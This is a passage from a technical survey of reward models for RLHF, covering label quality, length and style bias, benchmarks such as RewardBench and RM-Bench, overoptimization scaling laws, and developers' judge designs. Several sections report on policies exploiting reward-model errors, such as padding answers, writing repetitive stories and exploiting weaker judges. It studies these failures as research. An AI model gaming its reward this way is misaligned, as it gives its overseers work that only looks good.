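Liu and colleagues then relabeled their human-checked pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Who relabeled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
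|---|---|---|
| Language models | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

People working alone matched the original labels less often than language models with human guidance did, especially on objective questions, where an annotator may not know enough to check a proof or a program. This gap was likely from the start, because the original annotators also had help from language models. The table measures only consistency with one labeling process, not whether the labels were right.

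Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at 10 to 70 cents each. The total was roughly 100,000 human labels, fewer than one for every 200 pairs in the final dataset.

The team also tested its reward models against new human judgements, because models or programs supply the labels in most benchmarks. The Llama model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The test set is internal, so other researchers can't check whether it resembles the training data.

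### Matching the data to its use

A reward model most needs to rank the policy's own responses correctly, but other models wrote the responses in most public datasets. If one response in each pair comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, the reward model can fit many labels by recognizing the strong model's vocabulary or layout. Those clues don't help when both responses come from the same policy and differ by a single fact.

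In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert calls data "on-policy" when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative. Reinforcement learning uses the term more strictly, for data from the latest version of the policy. Lambert cites research showing that on-policy data is particularly important for effective RLHF, but also calls the need for it "not well documented". Much of the support is indirect. For example, Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages as the model improved. Ziegler and colleagues tested fresh labels directly and got mixed results.

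On-policy data is expensive to maintain because existing labels become less relevant whenever the policy changes. Liu and colleagues tried generating new responses to their prompts but couldn't afford to do so at the scale of their dataset, so they kept the public responses.

Their reward model was still useful for policy training. A Llama-3.1-8B policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after SFT. Reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 40.9, while the team's older 27-billion-parameter one raised it to 34.4. This suggests that a large, well-labeled collection can make up for responses from other models. However, the training prompts came from the team's own preference data, which may have favored the new reward model. The team also had no on-policy dataset to compare its collection with.

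A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose preferences it is tested on. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) found that two annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts chose the same summary 70% of the time. A reward model that copied one of those annotators perfectly would therefore score 70% when tested on the other's choices.

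Model-written labels can cause a similar mismatch. RewardBench's hard chat category mixes questions labelled by humans with questions labelled by GPT-4. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares its best model, trained on human labels, with an older Skywork model whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. The Skywork model led by at most 2.2 points on the three sets with human labels but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the three with GPT-4 labels. Anyone who saw only the combined scores, 91.4 for the Skywork model and 85.7 for the other, could easily conclude that the Skywork model was better at judging difficult answers in general.

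### How length and style become shortcuts

Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 65% of pairs, perhaps because longer answers tend to be more complete. A reward model that only favors length will be right on those pairs and wrong on the other 35%. It can also lower its average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.65. Length is much easier to detect than completeness, so the model may learn this rule first.

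Length alone can help predict which summary people prefer. Scheurer and colleagues generated five revisions of each summary and tried several ways of picking the best. Human evaluators ranked the longest revision above a randomly chosen one 65% of the time. When a language model picked the revision that best followed a person's feedback, evaluators ranked its choice above a random one 56% of the time.

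A policy can exploit this rule by padding its answers, and a test set with the same preference for length won't reveal the problem.

RM-Bench shows how much reward models rely on style. The 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM chose the right answer 92.1% of the time when that answer had the favored style, but only 54.0% when the wrong answer had it. For the Skywork-V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 97.0% and 86.5%. Cleaner data therefore seems to reduce the reliance on style without any change to the loss. The backbone matters too, because the smallest Qwen3 version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 90.3% and 54.8% after training on the same data.

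Contradictory labels may make reward models rely more on shortcuts. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences and found that reward models tended to learn from features such as text format. They describe this result as under-studied. One possible reason is that opposite labels cancel out whatever the annotators disagreed about, which leaves any feature common to both groups' choices as the easiest thing to learn.

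Annotation can also separate length from quality. Annotators for *HelpSteer2* rated verbosity separately from helpfulness, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.06, compared with 0.26 in the original HelpSteer.

### Rewarding answers that fit the question

A developer with biased labels can instead change the training loss. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a method called CARP in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. It is based on the idea that a good answer should contain enough information to work out the question. Padding and flattery reveal little about the question because they could appear in an answer to any question.

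The researchers took 20,000 prompts with four responses each. A frozen Llama 3 model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, and a second network turned each response into a sparse list of features. They then trained a decoder to predict the prompt's numbers from the response's features. Because differently written responses to a prompt shared the same target, training pushed the decoder to ignore their style.

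The decoder's squared error, s, measures how poorly a response matches its prompt. CARP adds it to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · (s(chosen) − s(rejected)) ),

where k sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 0.8 points higher. The ordinary loss is 0.37. If the chosen response also matches the prompt better, so that the added term is −0.5, the loss rises to 0.55 and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the rejected response matches better, the push is weaker. The reward model gradually learns to give extra credit to responses that fit the prompt, and it doesn't need the decoder once training is over.

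This causes trouble with harmful requests, where a refusal is the right answer but may look off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switched the added term off for the roughly 7% of training pairs in which the chosen response matched much worse than the rejected one.

They trained reward models from Gemma 2 on 70,000 pairs. The table shows RewardBench results for the 9-billion-parameter version. RRM is an earlier method that adds training examples to break the link between style and preference.

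| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average of categories | Average of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 86.8 |

The paper's main result is a rise from 83.2% to 86.8%, averaged over all pairs. Averaged over the four categories, the gain is 2.3 points. Hard chat and reasoning improved, while chat and safety got slightly worse. The table uses the value of k that worked best, so the gain may be smaller on a new test. With the 2-billion-parameter model, CARP scored higher than RRM on the category average but lower on the average over all pairs.

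The researchers tested for length bias with longer and shorter rewrites of the same helpful answers. The ordinary model's choices split about 25% to 75% between the two versions, though it isn't clear from the paper which version it preferred. CARP was close to neutral, with a split of 48% to 52%. When both answers were long but one had drifted off-topic, the ordinary model chose the relevant one 50.0% of the time and CARP 64.2%.

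The effect on selected responses was modest. In best-of-8 selection, the responses selected with CARP were about 3% shorter, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.3% to 49.9%. The unadjusted win rate didn't change.

Lu and colleagues prove that the decoder mostly ignores style, but the proof assumes that style is independent of the prompt. That is often false, since a request for an essay calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. They also warn that the method can reward a relevant answer that is wrong. An answer that repeats the question might also score well, which would give the policy a new shortcut.

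CARP's improvement is also small compared with the gain from better data on the same backbone. Liu and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on their checked pairs with the ordinary loss, and it scored 95.0 on RewardBench, about 12 points above the ordinary model in the table. They had far more pairs, so the gain can't all be due to clean labels. CARP could be added to their recipe, but neither paper tests whether it would still help.

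## Accuracy on benchmarks and usefulness in training

Comparisons of reward model designs usually rely on static accuracy, the share of a fixed set of preference pairs that a model orders correctly. Measuring it takes far less compute than training a policy. Static accuracy is a good guide for best-of-N selection, but in several experiments, training with the more accurate reward model produced a worse policy.

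### What RewardBench measures

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the better one scores higher, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

| Category | Prompts | Typical pair |
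|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong chatbot's response and a weak one's |
| Hard chat | 456 | A good response and one that looks good but answers a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful response, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | A correct solution or program and a faulty one |

RewardBench's overall score averages the categories. Within reasoning, the 447 math pairs count as much as the 984 coding pairs. The original score also included test sets from older preference datasets, at half weight. ArmoRM, which led the table in 2024, scored 89.0 with those test sets and would have scored 90.8 without them. The RewardBench figures from Ahrabian and colleagues are consistent with the version that excludes them, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

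Each math pair in the benchmark sets a human-written solution against a wrong one from a language model. A reward model could therefore do well without checking the math, just by recognizing human writing, as Li and colleagues' probe did with image captions. Several later models also score about 94 or 95, which leaves the benchmark little room to measure further improvement.

### Harder benchmarks

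*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Part of the drop may come from having to pick the best of four responses instead of two. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would score the correct response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its errors on the three pairs were independent. The actual figure would probably be higher, because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct response.

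The benchmark's six domains include factuality, math and safety. Another domain, precise instructions, uses constraints that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". The focus domain tests whether a response stays on topic.

The sixth domain, ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Suppose it gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "brown" 1.5. The order is correct, but the gap between the two right answers is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training a policy on those scores would push it toward "red" more strongly than away from "brown". The ties score therefore combines accuracy with a check on the sizes of these gaps.

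The table shows four of the leading models in the paper's results. LMUnit and Gemini are language models that act as judges.

| Model | Math | Precise instructions | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
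| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 69.9 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |

Skywork-V2 had the highest overall score in the paper. That score weights each domain equally, although the focus domain has 495 prompts and the ties domain has only 102. A developer who cared only about math and precise instructions would choose Gemini, which averages 75.9 on those two domains, compared with 72.0 for Skywork-V2.

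RM-Bench tests whether style can mislead a reward model. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each of about 1,330 prompts has three correct and three incorrect responses. Both sets come in the same three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

- In three easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style.
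- In three normal comparisons, the styles match.
- In three hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat guessing on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. A model that always preferred the more elaborate response would score 0% on these and 100% on the easy comparisons, where the right answer is more elaborate. The best models have since improved, and Skywork-V2's Llama version gets 86.5% of the hard comparisons right.

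### Why the ranking of designs changes

Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether a scalar head or DPO's implicit reward scores responses better. *RM-Bench* found that DPO models did better. On the original RewardBench, the leading scalar models scored about 75% on the older preference datasets, while most DPO models in the top 20 scored between 48% and 56%.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same three language models and the same preference data. The scalar model won 52.4% of the comparisons on new pairs from the training dataset and 95.2% on pairs from other datasets.

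The researchers then used each kind to label new responses for further rounds of DPO. The starting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two rounds raised this to 13.9% with the scalar model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

This is better evidence about the two designs than a leaderboard of published models, which differ in their backbones and training data. But Lin and colleagues mostly tested chat and summaries, while RM-Bench includes mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues also found that implicit rewards did better on those subjects after training on chat.

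The backbone and the training data can affect one domain much more than another. *RewardBench 2* trained its own reward models, and those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model beat 70-billion-parameter Llama models in math. Skywork's preference data helped most with focus and safety, and Tulu's helped most with factuality. A benchmark that gave more weight to math would therefore favor reward models built on Qwen, whatever head or loss the developer used.

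Developers may also tune their models to a popular test. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the RewardBench 2 team's own models, which the team had not tuned to either benchmark. The team sees this as a possible sign that other developers had optimized for the original RewardBench.

### From a benchmark score to a better policy

*RewardBench 2* tested whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. For best-of-N selection, it generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

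The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 mostly produced policies close to the DPO version, so benchmark differences within that range mattered little for the policy. However, the team reported the best checkpoint across many settings for each reward model, which may hide differences in how easy the reward models were to train with.

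Some of the most accurate reward models produced noticeably worse policies when used in training. These reward models either started from Llama's chat model instead of a Tulu model, or learned from preference data with different prompts from those used in policy training. The mismatch in starting models had the larger effect. The team recommends using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from a checkpoint related to the policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

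Best-of-N selection is probably easier to predict because its candidates all come from the starting policy. PPO keeps changing the policy, so the reward model has to score outputs that no fixed benchmark contains.

### How overoptimization develops

A policy that keeps training against an imperfect reward model eventually learns to exploit the model's errors instead of improving at the task. To measure this, researchers train the policy against one reward model, the proxy, and use a separate reference evaluator, often called a gold model, in place of human judgement. They then plot both models' scores as the policy moves away from its starting point.

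Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted curves to the reference evaluator's scores. As Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give it, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d),

where R is the reference evaluator's score and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current and starting policies. Here β is a fitted constant and not the strength of the KL penalty. Both constants depend on the proxy's parameter count and the amount of data used to train it.

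The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β · d. With α at 1 and β at 0.3, for example, the peak is at a distance of 10.3 and a score of 3.1. If a better proxy lowered β to 0.25, the peak would move to 20.1 and the score would rise to 5.0. A small improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more training before the score starts to fall. The score falls back to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

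Best-of-N selection both improves and overoptimizes at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning does. But it can't move the policy very far, because its KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. The relationship between the proxy's score and the reference evaluator's was similar for both methods.

Larger policies scored higher overall but gained less from optimization. They overoptimized by about as much as smaller ones and peaked at a similar KL divergence. At a given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised the proxy's score but did not measurably raise the reference evaluator's. In that setup, a developer could apparently have done as well without the penalty by stopping training at the same distance.

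Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and KL divergence, but it didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Judges that reason first and judges that answer directly

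*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a reference evaluator to test whether judges that write out their reasoning train better policies than judges that only name the better response. The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

The researchers began with 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each pair written for the same prompt, and labelled the higher-voted story as better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these pairs to make the reference evaluator, which answers directly. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label about 21,800 other pairs, on which they trained smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained the direct judges with SFT and the reasoning judges with GRPO, which gave a reward for each correct verdict.

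The reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating the written reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised it only to 64.7%.

The researchers then used each judge to train Qwen3 policies by online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the DPO update favored the winner. The trainer dropped pairs whose two verdicts canceled out. The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages of each run, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

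The table shows how much higher the policy's peak rating was with the direct judge, along with a 95% interval.

| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
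| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge won in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points. In five settings, the whole interval was above zero. The intervals cover only the sampling of comparisons, so they don't show how much the result might change if the researchers trained the models again.

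Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for direct judges. With 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner, at about step 130 of 460 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but Raychev and colleagues did not test this directly.

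More training could make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter direct judge to 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains were less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge beat the 14-billion-parameter one 1,507 to 1,451.

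These results don't show that written reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training, because the two kinds of judge also had different training objectives. The reference evaluator also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so it and the direct judges may share preferences that people don't have.

Raychev and colleagues checked this with a different judge, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which compared pairs of stories from the best policies in two settings. The direct judge's policy won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%), so the check is inconclusive. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges, it won only 17 of 40, although a lead of 135 Elo points would normally mean winning about 68%. In the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges, it won 25 of 40.

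A policy could also get a high rating when its stories lacked variety. When the policy and the direct judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak rating began with the same line. The reference evaluator compares two stories written for the same prompt, so it can't penalize repetition across prompts.

### Turning rankings into rewards

A generative judge can also lose much of its advantage when developers convert its verdicts into scores. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model and a generative judge from the same Llama model and the same 40,500 preference examples. The generative judge was much better at ranking responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but the policies trained with it were only slightly better.

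In the baseline, the reward for a response is the probability that the judge prefers it to a reference response from the current policy. The judge's written reasoning pushes that probability close to 0 or 1, so a response slightly better than the reference earns almost the same reward as one that is much better.

RRC uses only the verdicts and computes the reward by counting wins. One version compares the policy's responses to a prompt with one another, so the best of eight can win seven comparisons and the worst none. The other compares each response with a fixed set of anchor responses from a reference policy. The judge can also vote several times on each comparison.

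The table shows results for a Llama policy that reasons before answering, trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The first two columns are win rates on chat benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on math problems.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
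| Judge's probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| Wins against other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

Counting wins improved all three results, which suggests that the way a developer converts verdicts into rewards matters as much as the judge's accuracy. But the comparison with the scalar model is not entirely even, because the judge learned from human-written explanations that the scalar model didn't get. The main experiments also never convert the scalar model's scores into rankings, so part of the gain could come from a benefit that rankings would bring to any reward model.

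Anchors, which Wang and colleagues present as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, do so only if a developer uses few enough of them. With 16 responses and eight anchors, the judge makes 128 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take only 120.

Reasoning judges usually trained worse policies in the creative writing experiments too. This problem with scores can't explain that result, because those experiments used online DPO, which uses the judge's verdicts directly.

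### A small probe against a larger judge

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the judge between policy training runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on science questions with GRPO. The judge decided whether each response met each criterion in a rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum of those decisions.

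One judge was an ordinary Qwen3 chat model that wrote a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. The others were linear probes, each on a frozen Qwen3 model. The probes learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. The probes' rewards were probabilities, so a response could get partial credit for a criterion.

In the table, static agreement measures how closely a judge's decisions match GPT-4o's on a fixed set of responses, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores come from separately fitted probes. GPT-4o also graded the final policies from 0 to 1.

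| Judge | Static agreement | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained the best policy and took 2.3 hours for judging, compared with 25 for the written verdicts. Total training time fell less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because the other parts of training took as long as before.

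The 8-billion-parameter probe was the most accurate, but training with it produced the worst policy. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave more extreme rewards to the policy's responses. Many responses to the same prompt therefore received nearly the same reward, which gave GRPO little training signal.

The experiment is weaker evidence that probes are better than generative judges, because only the probes had learned from GPT-4o, which also graded the policies. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter generative judge on GPT-4o's verdicts raised its static agreement from 0.609 to 0.642, but the researchers didn't use that version to train a policy. In a blind test, people preferred the policy trained with the best probe to the starting policy on 72 of 100 questions, but they didn't compare it with the policy trained on written verdicts.

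### Why an accurate model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still make training slow. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that a policy usually writes. Accuracy doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three responses with true qualities of 10, 9 and 0. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Another scores them 1, 2 and −3, which reverses the top two. If the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each response, a small training step with the second model raises average quality 280 times as much as the same step with the first. Without a KL penalty, long training with the second model would bring the policy to a quality of 9 instead of 10, but the policy would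 get close to 9 much sooner than with the first model.

A developer could multiply the first model's scores by 100, and GRPO makes a similar adjustment when it divides by the spread of scores within each group. This would work well if the small differences between scores were reliable, but in a real reward model they also contain errors, which the adjustment magnifies by the same factor.

The best reward model also depends on the policy, because different policies produce different responses. A reward model that separates right answers from wrong ones but scores all right answers the same can improve a policy that is right half the time, but it provides almost no training signal for a policy that is always right, even if some of that policy's answers are much clearer than others. A benchmark that scores reward models without reference to a policy cannot detect this dependence.

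### Updating the scorer during training

If the right reward model depends on the policy, a developer may want to change the reward model as the policy learns. Retraining all of it after every step would take too much compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which needs less compute because it updates only a small part of the reward model.

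R2M feeds the reward model the policy's internal features for each response. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own features, and a scoring head turns the result into a reward. After each policy update, R2M trains the module and the head and keeps the reward model's backbone frozen.

The updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the response with the highest reward as "chosen" and the one with the lowest as "rejected", then applies the Bradley-Terry loss. It combines this with a second loss meant to spread out the scores within each group:

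loss = 0.7 · Bradley-Terry loss + 0.3 · group entropy.

R2M computes the entropy by standardizing the scores in a group and converting them into probabilities. Lower entropy means that more of the probability goes to a few responses. Huang and colleagues say that the entropy term enlarges the gaps between rewards, but standardizing removes the overall scale, so doubling every score leaves the entropy unchanged. The term can reward the model for widening some gaps relative to others, but not for widening them all by the same factor.

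The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The chat column gives the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2. The summary column gives a smaller policy's win rate at summarizing Reddit posts.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 22.9 | 42.3 |
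| Fixed | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Further trained on labelled pairs before RLOO | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Scoring head updated during training | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M did best on both tasks. The policy's features helped only after the reward model had learned to use them. Without updates, they lowered the chat score about as much as random noise did. Updating only the scoring head improved chat but made summaries worse, so updating a scorer during training doesn't always help.

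The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy. This is surprising because the method uses no new labels. If the model gives its highest score to a bad response, the next update strengthens that preference. The policy's features may help correct some of these errors. However, the training prompts came from the same dataset as the test pairs, so accuracy might improve less on unfamiliar prompts. Huang and colleagues also did not compare R2M with collecting new human labels during training, which had improved summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

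## What developers' published recipes use

Technical reports on openly released language models show that since 2023, developers have moved tasks with checkable answers from reward models to programs that test the answer. For many of the remaining tasks, DeepSeek and NVIDIA now use models that write out a judgement instead of models with scalar heads.

### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3

Meta's recipe in *Llama 2* (2023) resembles InstructGPT's but uses much more data. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons and added public datasets. It trained two scalar reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model might not score both well when the two goals conflict. Both started from chat model checkpoints so that they would share the chat model's knowledge. Meta was concerned that a reward model lacking some of that knowledge could favor invented facts.

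During policy training, Meta used the safety score for prompts it had marked as risky and for responses with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses.

The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. Agreement was 80.7% when annotators considered one response significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference or were unsure. Meta expected that, all else being equal, a more accurate reward model would lead directly to a better chat model. Later experiments, including those in *RewardBench 2*, showed that training a policy against a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy.

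In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used reward models mostly to select training data. It sampled several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring ones, and then trained it with DPO, which took less compute than PPO. Other reward models filtered out math solutions with incorrect steps, while parsers and unit tests checked code.

For some of Llama 3's coding data, earlier versions of the model gave each response one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only responses that earned both. Benchmark results fell at first because the filter removed too many of the hard problems. Meta fixed this by revising some of the hardest examples until they passed.

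In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek describes using rules to score responses wherever it could, because a policy has few ways to manipulate them. For example, a program can compare a math answer with the known result or run a coding solution on test cases. A reward model scored the rest, including creative writing and free-form answers that had to match a reference. DeepSeek trained this model from DeepSeek-V3's SFT checkpoints, using preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. DeepSeek believes that including this reasoning makes reward hacking less likely.

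### Seven recipes compared

NVIDIA has published four detailed recipes in less than a year, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). DeepSeek describes its newer approach in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table covers only learned scorers that supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, so it leaves out Llama 3.

| Report | Starting checkpoint | Output | Preference data | What it scores |
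|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Llama 2 chat models | Separate scalar scores for helpfulness and safety | 1.4 million comparisons by Meta, plus public data | All chat responses |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | DeepSeek-V3 after SFT | A reward, learned from examples with reasoning | Preference data with written reasoning | Free-form answers and creative writing |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | Written reasoning, two scores and a ranking | HelpSteer3, votes from LMArena, synthetic safety data | Responses in the RLHF stage |
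| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | Judgement guided by written principles | HelpSteer3, votes from LMArena, newer human preferences | Chat, including safety and identity |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The policy itself | Written judgement guided by rubrics | A small, varied set of human annotations | Tasks that are hard to verify |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Nemotron 3 Ultra after SFT | Two scores and a ranking for each principle, then overall | A larger set than for earlier Nemotron judges | Mainly chat |
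| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | A new variant of the Ultra judge | A score for each rubric, averaged | Ultra's mix with newly collected preferences | Chat |

(LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena.)

All seven recipes start the text reward model from a pretrained language model that has already had some chat or reasoning training, a choice Ahrabian and colleagues' results support. None of the newer recipes uses a plain scalar head.

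Developers differ over whether the reward model should come from the same family as the policy. Meta and DeepSeek used their own models, while NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3 for the first two Nemotron models. *RewardBench 2* found that policies did worse when their reward models started from a different model family. Those experiments used smaller scalar models, so the result may not apply to a large generative judge.

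NVIDIA switched to its own model because it found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller or less capable. Reasoning judges reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, so NVIDIA built a new reward model on Ultra and gave it more training data. Its experience is consistent with the creative writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, in which larger judges generally trained better policies. InstructGPT, by contrast, used a reward model much smaller than its largest policy.

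### How NVIDIA's judge works

The version in *Nemotron 3 Nano* takes a conversation and two possible responses. It generates a description of the responses' strengths and weaknesses, scores each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, using the reward

R = −10 · F − |P₁ − G₁| − |P₂ − G₂| − |P_r − G_r|,

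where F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. P₁ and P₂ are the judge's scores, P_r is its ranking, and the G values are the correct ones from the training data.

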